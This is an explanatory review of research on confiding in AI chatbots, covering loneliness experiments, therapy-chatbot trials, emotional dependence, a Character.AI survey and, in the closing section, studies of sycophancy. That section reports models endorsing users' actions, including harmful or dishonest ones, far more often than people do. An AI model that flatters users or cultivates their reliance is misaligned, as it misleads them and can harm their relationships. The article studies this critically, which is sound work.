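| Chatting with Jessie, believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points both in people who talked to the chatbot Jessie, knowing it was AI, and in people who talked to another participant. Both effects were small (d = 0.25 and 0.24). Loneliness also fell in people who watched YouTube, but that drop could be due to chance. People who sat alone with their thoughts became lonelier, so Jessie looks much better when compared with doing nothing than with watching YouTube.

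The experiment had only about 50 people in each group, so it could easily miss a moderate difference and can't show that a chatbot and a stranger work equally well. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the procedure. The results were similar with those people included.

In a later experiment, 713 people reported their loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking beforehand had made people think about it. Average loneliness was 25.6 after talking to Jessie and 36.9 after using a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units (d = 0.40). In a related experiment, fifteen minutes with such a limited chatbot left people's loneliness unchanged, though it might have annoyed them.

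De Freitas and colleagues did not ask participants to confide in the chatbot, Jessie. Participants could spend the whole time discussing films, so these results show the effect of friendly conversation. Confiding something like a hidden debt might bring more relief, or it might leave someone more upset.

### Feeling heard by a machine

People feel heard when they think a listener is paying attention, understands them and respects what they say. To test whether feeling heard matters, De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who used a chatbot called Jessie and by 2.1 points among those who used a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses. It did not fall among those who used the third chatbot, a limited program.

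On a 100-point scale, people rated how heard they felt at 70.6 with Jessie, 24.9 with the assistant and 11.5 with the limited program. The researchers attributed more of Jessie's advantage to this feeling than to how well Jessie handled the conversation. But they measured feeling heard and loneliness at the same time, and someone who has just cheered up may rate a listener more generously.

*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that people felt more heard by replies written by AI than by replies written by humans, but felt less heard when told that a reply came from AI.

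In Raveendhran and Foulk's label experiments, by contrast, people were less anxious when they thought a reply came from AI. The two results are compatible if the AI label makes people feel both safer and less understood. A man ashamed of his debts might still feel better overall because he worries less about being judged. A grieving widow has little to be judged for, so the label might only make her feel less understood. No experiment has yet compared people in these two situations.

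### How telling someone might help

Disclosure could help in several ways. Someone who has hidden a problem for years may be relieved to have told anyone at all. Putting feelings into words may make them clearer and easier to manage, as it would in a diary. A listener's understanding may make the person feel less alone. Telling a chatbot may also be practice for telling someone else.

Being understood is the explanation researchers have tested most directly. The published version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) reports that neither self-disclosure nor distraction alone explains the drop in loneliness. This suggests that the chatbot's replies matter and that typing about oneself is not enough. But the experiments measured loneliness, and writing something down could still ease shame or worry.

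These experiments did not test whether revealing a secret brings relief. Researchers could test this by asking people to type a secret either to a chatbot or into a blank document, then asking a week later how often they had thought about it. Slepian's research on human confidants suggests that how often people think about a secret is a better measure than mood alone, since people who dwell on a secret tend to be worse off.

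The evidence on practice consists mostly of users' own accounts. Some users of Character.AI, quoted in the supplement to a study discussed below, said that chatbots had helped them practise communicating. For the man with the credit cards, the obvious test would be whether he tells his partner. A mood questionnaire at the end of the chat wouldn't measure this, and a conversation might score better if it made him comfortable enough to put off telling his partner.

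### What therapy chatbots can do

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model. The trial tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College developed, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

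Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The researchers report a large effect (d = 0.85). Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot.

People on the waiting list improved too, because many people volunteer for a trial when they feel especially bad and would have recovered somewhat anyway. Without a comparison group, Therabot would have appeared responsible for the whole 6.1-point improvement. Comparing it with a waiting list corrects for this, but still makes a treatment look better than a stricter comparison would.

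People given a treatment expect it to help, and this expectation can itself improve how they feel or how they answer a questionnaire. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so they may be disappointed, or delay trying anything else because help is on its way. They also miss out on the daily routine and attention that come with any programme. A trial could compare a therapy chatbot with a self-help course that takes as much time, or with a human therapist, to find out how much the chatbot itself contributes.

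Dropout can also make a treatment look more effective than it is, if people who find it useless leave and researchers analyse only those who remain. A comparison group with less to do usually loses fewer people, so the two groups become less alike even if researchers assigned people to them at random.

People who sign up for therapy chatbots often have the worries about judgement described earlier. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025) surveyed 527 people who wanted to use Clare, a therapy chatbot that people talk to by phone. Avoiding embarrassment was a motive for 36%, and 35% were concerned about their appearance in face-to-face consultations.

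A few days after their first call, 348 users rated their working alliance with Clare (their bond with it and their agreement on goals and tasks) at an average of 3.76 out of 5. In human therapy, a good alliance often accompanies better results, but this survey doesn't show whether anyone's symptoms improved. People who disliked the first call were probably less likely to answer. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes Clare.

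Results from a supervised therapy chatbot do not carry over to general-purpose chatbots. Therabot's developers trained it to deliver particular treatments, and clinicians and researchers monitored its messages during the trial. Clare's safety system directs users in severe distress to hotlines and blocks them from continuing, and human moderators review the messages it flags. When someone confides in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, nobody has assessed their condition, no clinician is following the conversation, and they can take it in any direction. The Therabot trial is good evidence that a language model can help deliver a treatment, but it doesn't show that confiding in a general-purpose chatbot relieves depression.

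### A week or two of conversation

De Freitas and colleagues also asked people to talk to Jessie for 15 minutes every day for a week, using a version that could remember earlier conversations. A comparison group only reported how lonely they felt each day. In the chatbot group, 23% dropped out, leaving 314 people. In the comparison group, 14% dropped out, leaving 362. The results were similar when the analysis included the people who dropped out.

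On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before each conversation to 30.7 after it (d = 0.20), but it had mostly returned by the next day. The published version calls these reductions "momentary". Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but it declined at least as fast among people who had no chatbot, so the daily relief didn't seem to build up.

The trial in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding comparison. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a brief journal entry each day.

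Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot, Sam, reduced negative mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students offered support in return more often when they were texting a person than when they were texting Sam. Li suggests that people may need to care for someone else to feel less lonely, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back".

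Another, simpler explanation is that new students often feel lonely because they know nobody at their university. Texting another student there may gain them an acquaintance, which a chatbot can't provide. The trial is therefore less informative about someone who has plenty of friends but can't bring himself to tell any of them about his debts.

### A month of personal conversations

The strongest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the others carried on as usual. By the end, the group asked to talk to AI was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the others, and ate dinner alone more often.

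*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 people. The group that used AI rated their conversations as enjoyable, but felt worse at the end of the month and spent less time with friends and family in person. Fréget suggests that AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or keep people dwelling on their problems, leaving them less inclined to go out or call somebody.

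The researchers assigned people at random, so the differences between the groups probably result from being asked to have these conversations. The effect of choosing to have them may differ. Many participants may never have wanted to discuss their lives with AI, and Shi and colleagues found that people who wanted a human partner gained less from talking to AI than people who had chosen AI. Being told to have a personal conversation every evening may also make people think more about what is wrong with their lives. The researchers could have measured how much of the harm came from the AI by adding a third group that wrote in a diary every day.

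An experiment with more than 12,000 people can detect changes too small for most of them to notice, so results that are "consistently adverse" can all be slight. Still, this experiment makes it hard to argue that encouraging everyone to talk to chatbots would reduce loneliness. It is weaker evidence about people who occasionally confide in one because there is nobody else they dare tell.

The 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one helped or harmed people overall. Assigning people to personal rather than impersonal conversations made no significant difference to their loneliness. People who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, but they may have used it more because they were having a bad month.

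### A year of use

A few studies cover longer periods, though none controlled who used a chatbot. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which Elizabeth Dunn and Dunnigan Folk surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Repeated surveys can show whether changes in chatbot use tend to come before or after changes in how people feel.

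*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found that increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but no significant decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. People who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more.

It is therefore fairly plausible that loneliness leads people to use chatbots, but less certain that chatbots then make them lonelier. The analyses were exploratory, so some patterns may be due to chance, and the authors urge caution. An event such as a divorce could also increase both chatbot use and later loneliness.

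Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research that followed people's Reddit posts over time, comparing members of companion-app communities with similar users who showed no sign of using such apps. Distress is hard to measure from posts, because someone who has grown used to confiding in a chatbot may also write more openly about problems they already had.

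### The Character.AI study

The most direct evidence linking disclosure to lower well-being comes from a survey of 1,131 American adults who used the companion app Character.AI. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Participants answered questions about their friends and relatives and their use of chatbots. They also rated six statements about their well-being from 1 to 7, including "I feel lonely" and "I am satisfied with my life".

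Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a point lower on well-being than other users with the same intensity of use.

In this group, people who disclosed more readily had lower well-being, by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation in disclosure. Among everyone else, those who disclosed more readily had slightly higher well-being, by 0.08 points per standard deviation. The group contained only about 130 people. When the researchers instead grouped everyone who described a chatbot as a friend or partner, the relationship between disclosure and well-being did not differ significantly between that group and everyone else.

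The study also measured willingness to disclose more than disclosure itself. People rated statements such as "I feel less embarrassed sharing personal information with a character chatbot." These statements come close to measuring whether people feel unjudged, so the result could mean that the companionship-seekers who felt safest with a chatbot were also the least happy.

Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports that intense use was correlated with poor well-being among people with small social networks, which is a stronger claim than the paper's figures support. The table shows what the paper's estimates imply, in points above or below the average user. "Small" and "light" mean one standard deviation below average, and "large" and "heavy" mean one above.

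| Close friends and relatives | Light chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 below | 0.15 below |
| Large network | 0.37 above | 0.65 above |

Heavy users with small networks had below-average well-being, but that of light users with equally small networks was much lower. The figures don't show that heavy use helped them either. The researchers measured intensity of use partly by whether people agreed that they were proud of using chatbots and felt at ease discussing private matters with several of them, and cheerful people may be more inclined to agree with such statements.

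### Why the study cannot show cause

Zhang and colleagues surveyed each participant only once, so they can't tell whether disclosure lowered people's well-being or unhappy people disclosed more. The second is very plausible, since people with serious troubles have more to confide. In the conversations that some participants donated, the messages with the most personal disclosures often concerned emotional distress (60.8%), suicidal thoughts (18.0%) or substance use (17.5%).

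A third factor could also produce the pattern. Suppose a woman's closest friend dies. She becomes unhappy, looks for company on Character.AI and tells a character things she used to tell her friend. The survey would record that she had low well-being, used the chatbot for companionship and disclosed a lot to it, even if the conversations had done her some good. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and relationship status, among other things, but they could not adjust for every loss or illness.

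The donated conversations come from an unusual group, although they might seem more trustworthy than questionnaires. There were 237 donors according to the paper and 244 according to Stanford. Donors received an extra $20, had to install a browser extension, and could choose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages. According to the published supplement, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, donors disclosed more readily than other participants, had lower well-being, were more often single and had used the app for longer.

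Because of this selection, the donated chats don't show what users in general talk about. Emotional and social support appeared in 80.3% of donated sessions, but donors may have been the users most likely to seek it, or may have chosen to share those sessions.

Selection can also create or hide a relationship. Suppose people donate only if they are very open or very unhappy. Donors who are not very open must then be very unhappy. Researchers who looked only at donors would therefore find that more open people tended to be happier, even if openness and happiness were unrelated among users as a whole.

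The finding about disclosure and well-being avoids this problem because it comes from the full survey. The researchers also found that donors with a larger share of companionship conversations had lower well-being, but selection could distort that result. To correct for this statistically, they used age, gender, relationship status and time on the app to estimate how likely each person was to donate. They left out well-being and willingness to disclose, although both predicted who donated, so the correction had to rely on assumptions to account for those two factors.

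The full survey also had a selection problem, because it included only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. It therefore missed people who quit early, whether they felt better or worse.

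## Does it make people dependent or draw them away from human help?

The average participant in the main trial of ChatGPT showed little emotional dependence on it. People who used it for longer showed more, but it isn't clear that the extra use was the cause. In a US survey, young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice were more likely than others to have talked to a doctor. But in the largest experiment so far, daily personal conversations with AI reduced the time people spent with others.

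### Heavy use is not dependence

A teacher who spends an hour a day planning lessons with ChatGPT uses it heavily but may not mind losing it. Someone else may open it only twice a month, when panicking, yet be emotionally dependent on it because they feel unable to cope without it and are distressed when they can't use it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people who use AI a similar amount may do so for casual enjoyment, for extra reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

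| | Question | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | How much do people use it? | Minutes or messages a day |
| Preference | Whom would they rather talk to? | A choice between a chatbot and a person |
| Emotional dependence | Do they need it to cope? | Agreement with statements in a questionnaire |
| Replacement | Does it take the place of people? | Time with friends and family, meals eaten alone, help sought from professionals |

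Any of these can occur without the others. The man with the credit cards may prefer to discuss his debt with ChatGPT and still see his friends as often as before. Or he may see less of them because he can't afford restaurants, which could look like replacement in a survey.

Dependence is the hardest of the four to measure. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that many questionnaires are adapted from older scales for smartphone or social media addiction, while others cover symptoms such as craving and withdrawal. It warns that these questions may not distinguish emotional dependence from functional dependence, which is relying on a tool to get things done. A programmer who would struggle to work without ChatGPT could score high even if they had never told it anything personal.

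The AI Attachment Scale gives separate scores for feeling close to an AI, using it in place of human contact, and thinking it deserves respect or moral consideration. A person could therefore score high on closeness and low on substitution. Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed the scale and tested its 15 questions on 1,259 people (*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*).

### The 28-day ChatGPT trial

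The trial by MIT and OpenAI, which Fang and colleagues first reported in March 2025, measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive, compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which paired a kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended) with a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice). After the first week, average dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 and average problematic use was 1.20, both close to the minimum of 1.

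People assigned to the text version talked for 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice. They also talked longer when they could choose the subject (6.02 minutes) than when the researchers set a personal one (5.12) or an impersonal one (4.92).

It is less clear that the conditions affected anything else. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used either voice became less dependent than people who used text, and that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. In the revised version, they report no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

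The original analysis could have produced such differences by adjusting for how many minutes people talked each day, because the conditions themselves affected that number. Someone who spends ten minutes a day typing to a plain text chatbot is probably keener on it than someone who spends ten minutes with a voice designed to hold their attention. Comparing them would make text seem to cause more dependence, even if it doesn't.

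Both versions report that people who chose to use ChatGPT for longer, whatever their condition, ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. The analysis adjusted for their starting scores, but the study did not assign anyone to use it for longer, so this is only a correlation, as in the Character.AI survey.

Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so the researchers can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause of both changes.

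The study was also a fairly weak test of confiding. Shi and colleagues classified only 43.1% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, and 9.6% in the open-ended group. Spending a month reflecting on what one is grateful for is unlikely to have the same effect as spending it talking about a secret debt.

### A small group of heavy users

*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes both the trial and a companion study, in which Jason Phang of OpenAI and his colleagues looked at ordinary use. They ran automated classifiers on over three million ChatGPT conversations to find signs of emotional engagement, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

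The trial's low averages are weak evidence about the people most at risk. If one user in 200 became seriously dependent, a trial of 981 people would include about five of them, too few to noticeably change the averages. The logs can be used to identify heavy users, but they don't show whether heavy use made those people dependent or they were already struggling.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

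Researchers can study cause and effect by changing how the chatbot behaves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this, run by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal settings anyone can download and alter.

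A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to the model's own to make it more relationship-seeking, or subtract to make it less so. A relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers set the strength at one of five levels, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), and also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal subjects or British politics.

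At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Yet these versions increased both people's sadness when the conversations ended and their intention to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points on average. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that researchers have also studied in drug use and gambling.

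The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people may feel a little sad at the end of any pleasant routine. Participants could also take extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did, though some may have done so out of politeness. Those who said goodbye reported much more sadness than those who did not (65.6 compared with 35.9).

The subject people discussed is more relevant to confiding. People who discussed emotional subjects scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Those who discussed emotional subjects also became more comfortable sharing personal information and more interested in future AI companionship.

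This is good evidence that personal conversations increase reliance, but the measure of reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using information it had provided, which is not the same as emotional dependence. Someone who has spent a month discussing her marriage has had more advice to act on than someone who has spent it debating housing policy. People may also act on advice after much less than a month. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

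Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as showing "signals of dependency formation", because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and their sadness at parting rose or fell. If the ratings had drifted at random, about a quarter of people would have landed in each group, so the 23% figure doesn't mean that nearly a quarter became dependent.

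For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional subjects, it was one more for every 11.

The model was far smaller than the best commercial ones, but its behaviour was not unusual. Attachment peaked at a moderate strength of about 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would score 0.28 on the same scale, closer to that peak than to either extreme.

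In the trial that compared a chatbot with a fellow student, UBC reports that students who had texted another student were the most likely to continue after the study ended, followed by those who had talked to the chatbot and then those who had kept a journal. But a chatbot may be much harder to give up for someone who has nobody else to text.

### Is it an addiction?

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this addiction. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, published in May 2026, argues for treating intense chatbot relationships as a possible behavioural addiction, like gambling. It suggests that chatbots may be compelling because talking to them takes little effort and gives a lasting impression of being understood. It also suggests that vulnerable users may then expect the same responsiveness from people. But the most direct evidence it cites on psychiatric harm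 is case reports and conceptual papers.

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025) question the idea of chatbot addiction because there is too little evidence that people described as addicted suffer serious consequences or can't function. People addicted to gambling, by contrast, can lose their savings and still be unable to stop. Agreeing on a questionnaire that you would miss a chatbot doesn't show that you have lost control over using it.

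Studies differ in how they define addiction and attachment to AI. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a July 2026 review, describes one study that defines generative AI addiction as an excessive attachment that makes it difficult to stop. Another study treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond. Many people would feel incomplete without their phone, but few are attached to it as they are to a friend.

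Researchers could miss real suffering if they look only for dependence that resembles gambling addiction. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes looking for people who repeatedly fail to adapt when one particular AI relationship changes or ends, and whose distress lasts or interferes with daily life. Someone who grieves for a week after a companion app closes and then recovers would not count. The editorial presents this pattern as a hypothesis to test, not an established disorder.

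Feeling unjudged could contribute to dependence by encouraging people to disclose more. Reviewing earlier research, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a sequence in which people see the chatbot as free of judgement and receive affirming replies, so they disclose more, which strengthens the relationship and their reliance on it. The sequence is plausible, but most of the earlier studies examined its steps separately.

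*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) gives examples of companion users' conversations in which participants expressed dependence after describing their problems and receiving support. One chatbot, Alaric, tended to answer with expressions of care, which the researchers thought might reinforce the user's reliance. Another participant was sad to be venting to an AI and said there seemed to be nobody else to turn to. That distress seems to have come from having no one to confide in, and taking away the chatbot would not have fixed it.

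### Do chatbots replace other people?

The experiment in France provides the best evidence that language models can draw people away from others. The people whom Fréget and colleagues asked to talk to AI every day ate dinner alone more often and saw less of their friends and family. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, gives planned dates of 5 January to 28 February 2026, and participants chose their own AI tool, so many probably used newer models than the GPT-4o in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

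But people who eat alone more often may still have someone to confide in. The participants' mood also worsened, and people often see less of others when they feel low. A man could skip dinner with his brother because he is miserable, not because he would rather talk to ChatGPT.

Neither the MIT and OpenAI trial nor the British one contradicts this result. Fang and colleagues found that the assigned conditions made no significant difference to how much people socialised. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of relationship-seeking AI on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. But both trials mainly compared one kind of chatbot use with another. If every kind of daily use reduced contact with people by the same amount, these comparisons would not show it.

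A change in stated preference is even weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues found that a month of assigned personal conversations made people less willing to choose a human for personal talk, but they did not check whether people then confided in friends less.

### Young people who also talk to a doctor

In a survey of young Americans, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to talk to a doctor, which suggests that chatbots aren't mostly replacing people, at least not doctors.

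*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* surveyed a nationally representative sample and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Among those who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months, 27.7% had done so. These figures imply that about 30% of chatbot users had recently spoken to a doctor, compared with about 19% of non-users. Even after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, the odds of having used a chatbot were 1.89 times as high among those who had spoken to a doctor.

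Even if chatbot users seek more help from other people than non-users do, this doesn't show that chatbots lead them to seek it. Someone with severe anxiety has more reason to turn to a chatbot, a sister and a doctor than someone who feels fine. Chatbot users could therefore talk to more people than non-users do, even if chatbots made them talk to fewer than they otherwise would. Comparing people with equally severe problems would help, but some would still be more inclined than others to seek help of any kind.

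In the same survey, 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. This does not show that they were isolated. A girl may tell her mother about her panic attacks but never mention that she also asked ChatGPT about them.

### Practice for telling a person

One way chatbots could lead people to human help is by letting them rehearse what they need to say. The man with the credit cards has never said "I lied about my bonus" to anyone. After typing it once and seeing a reply that treats the problem as manageable, he may find it easier to say aloud. The chatbot might also tell him what a debt adviser does, so he knows who to ring and what to expect.

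In *Judgment-Free but Not Risk-Free*, Perry (2026) surveyed 30 people who used AI for personal conversation and 25 who did not. The results fit this explanation. Of the users, 80% had discussed embarrassing personal problems with AI, and 57% had later sought professional help for something they first discussed with it. Users who felt safer with AI also tended to score higher on seeking help (r = 0.51).

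The survey is suggestive at best. The 57% is only 17 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. Many of the 17 might have gone to a doctor anyway and used AI first because it was easier to reach. Perry also discusses talking to AI about embarrassing problems as a form of help-seeking. If the help-seeking score counted this, people who felt safe with AI would naturally score higher.

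Users were also much more willing than non-users to disclose things to new acquaintances (d = 1.08). But among users, feeling safe with AI was barely related to this willingness (r = 0.11). Perry concludes that the feeling of safety doesn't carry over to other people, but practice in putting difficult things into words does. The survey didn't test the effect of practice. Open people may simply be more willing to tell things to acquaintances, chatbots and researchers.

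### An easier option that leaves the fear in place

The other explanation is that confiding in a chatbot relieves enough distress to make telling a person seem less urgent. The man feels better and puts off the conversation with his partner. Nothing has tested his expectation that she would despise him, so it remains as strong as before, and the chatbot is again the easier choice the next time he feels ashamed.

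Comfort with one listener may not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues provide the best argument for this, describing disclosure as a continuing process whose results depend on who hears it and how they respond.

Stigma can also keep people out of treatment. *As Effective as You Perceive It* lists avoiding treatment and expecting discrimination among the obstacles to getting help for mental health problems, and adds that self-stigma often leads people to dwell on their faults. A chatbot that spares someone other people's disapproval might not reduce their self-stigma, though it could if a kind reply leads them to see the problem differently. Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't settle this, because few studies have measured self-stigma before and after people confide.

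Some chatbots reduce the stigma of mental illness. Chen and colleagues describe programs that introduce people to a character with a mental illness, or teach them to take such a person's perspective. People who used them blamed those with mental illness less and were more willing to help them. But the designers of these programs planned the conversations to change attitudes towards other people, which is not the case when someone tells ChatGPT a secret.

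Rehearsal and avoidance could occur in the same person. A woman might practise describing her symptoms to ChatGPT, book an appointment with a doctor, and still never tell her husband. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may offer an easier route into screening or referral. They cite a study in which members of the armed forces reported more symptoms of mental illness to a virtual interviewer than in their standard post-deployment assessment. Such disclosures can lead directly to treatment if a clinician receives the answers, whereas someone who confides in ChatGPT usually has to seek further help on their own.

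Chatbots built for mental health might encourage people to take that step. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used such a chatbot. By ten weeks, their symptoms had eased on average, they were less lonely and they interacted more with other people, although 57.2% fell into a group whose symptoms did not respond. The study had no comparison group, so some of these changes might have happened without the chatbot. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which develops such chatbots.

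## Does a listener that does not judge also fail to disagree?

A chatbot that does not judge its users often fails to disagree with them too. When people describe a quarrel, chatbots take their side far more often than strangers do, and people who get this support become more certain that they were right. A reply can be warm and still express disagreement. Models can also respond gently to a user who has a condition while giving harsh answers about other people who have it.

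### Three replies to one quarrel

Suppose the man with the credit cards argues with his partner. She asks why they can't afford a holiday this year, and he shouts that she thinks about nothing but money. He later tells a chatbot about the argument, says she started it, and asks whether he was wrong.

An accepting reply might be, "Her question seems to have frightened you, and it must be lonely to carry this by yourself." An approving one might be, "You're under enormous pressure, and she should have seen that. Anyone would have snapped." A reply that accepts him but questions what he did might be, "I can see why that question frightened you. But she doesn't know about the debt, so she may have no idea why you shouted. How do you think last night looked to her?"

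Rogers's distinction between accepting a person and approving of an act applies here, because only the approving reply excuses the shouting. But the purely accepting reply doesn't answer his question about whether he was wrong, so he may assume that the chatbot agrees with him. Only the questioning reply addresses his partner's point of view, which the chatbot can't hear from her.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

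*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people and 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what someone had done or planned to do. *Science* published the study in March 2026, five months after the researchers posted a first version (2025).

In response to general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51%. The models also endorsed the action in 47% of statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

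The paper's headline figure is that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% matches the average of the three results (48, 51 and 47), so it appears to be a percentage-point gap. If so, models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice questions, compared with 39% for people.

In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins, and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

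For the advice questions and the harmful acts, the rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice questions, so the 87% excludes most replies.

It also matters which people the AI is compared with. Reddit strangers have no stake in the quarrel and nothing to lose by being harsh, whereas a close friend might take the writer's side more often. In a published response to the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake because users often see AI as neutral, and they found similar results with judgements from paid online workers.

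### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two, people imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had blamed for a quarrel, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, live experiment, people discussed a quarrel from their own past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on 7-point scales, after endorsement than after disapproval.

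| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, wording varied | 804 | 2.04 higher | 1.45 lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | 1.53 higher | 1.03 lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 1.04 higher | 0.49 lower |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

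People nevertheless rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model 6% to 9% more. In the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

Warm, humanlike wording made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The change came from endorsing the act, which is a good reason to distinguish approval from warmth. Telling people that a reply came from AI didn't weaken the effect of the endorsement, although they trusted the reply less than one they thought a human had written.

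These experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show whether endorsement made people surer or disapproval made them doubt themselves. The researchers explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement, as the man might take the purely accepting reply.

In the live experiment, nobody could check who was at fault. A woman whose sister had treated her badly might be right to feel surer of her position and not apologise. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, so they don't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

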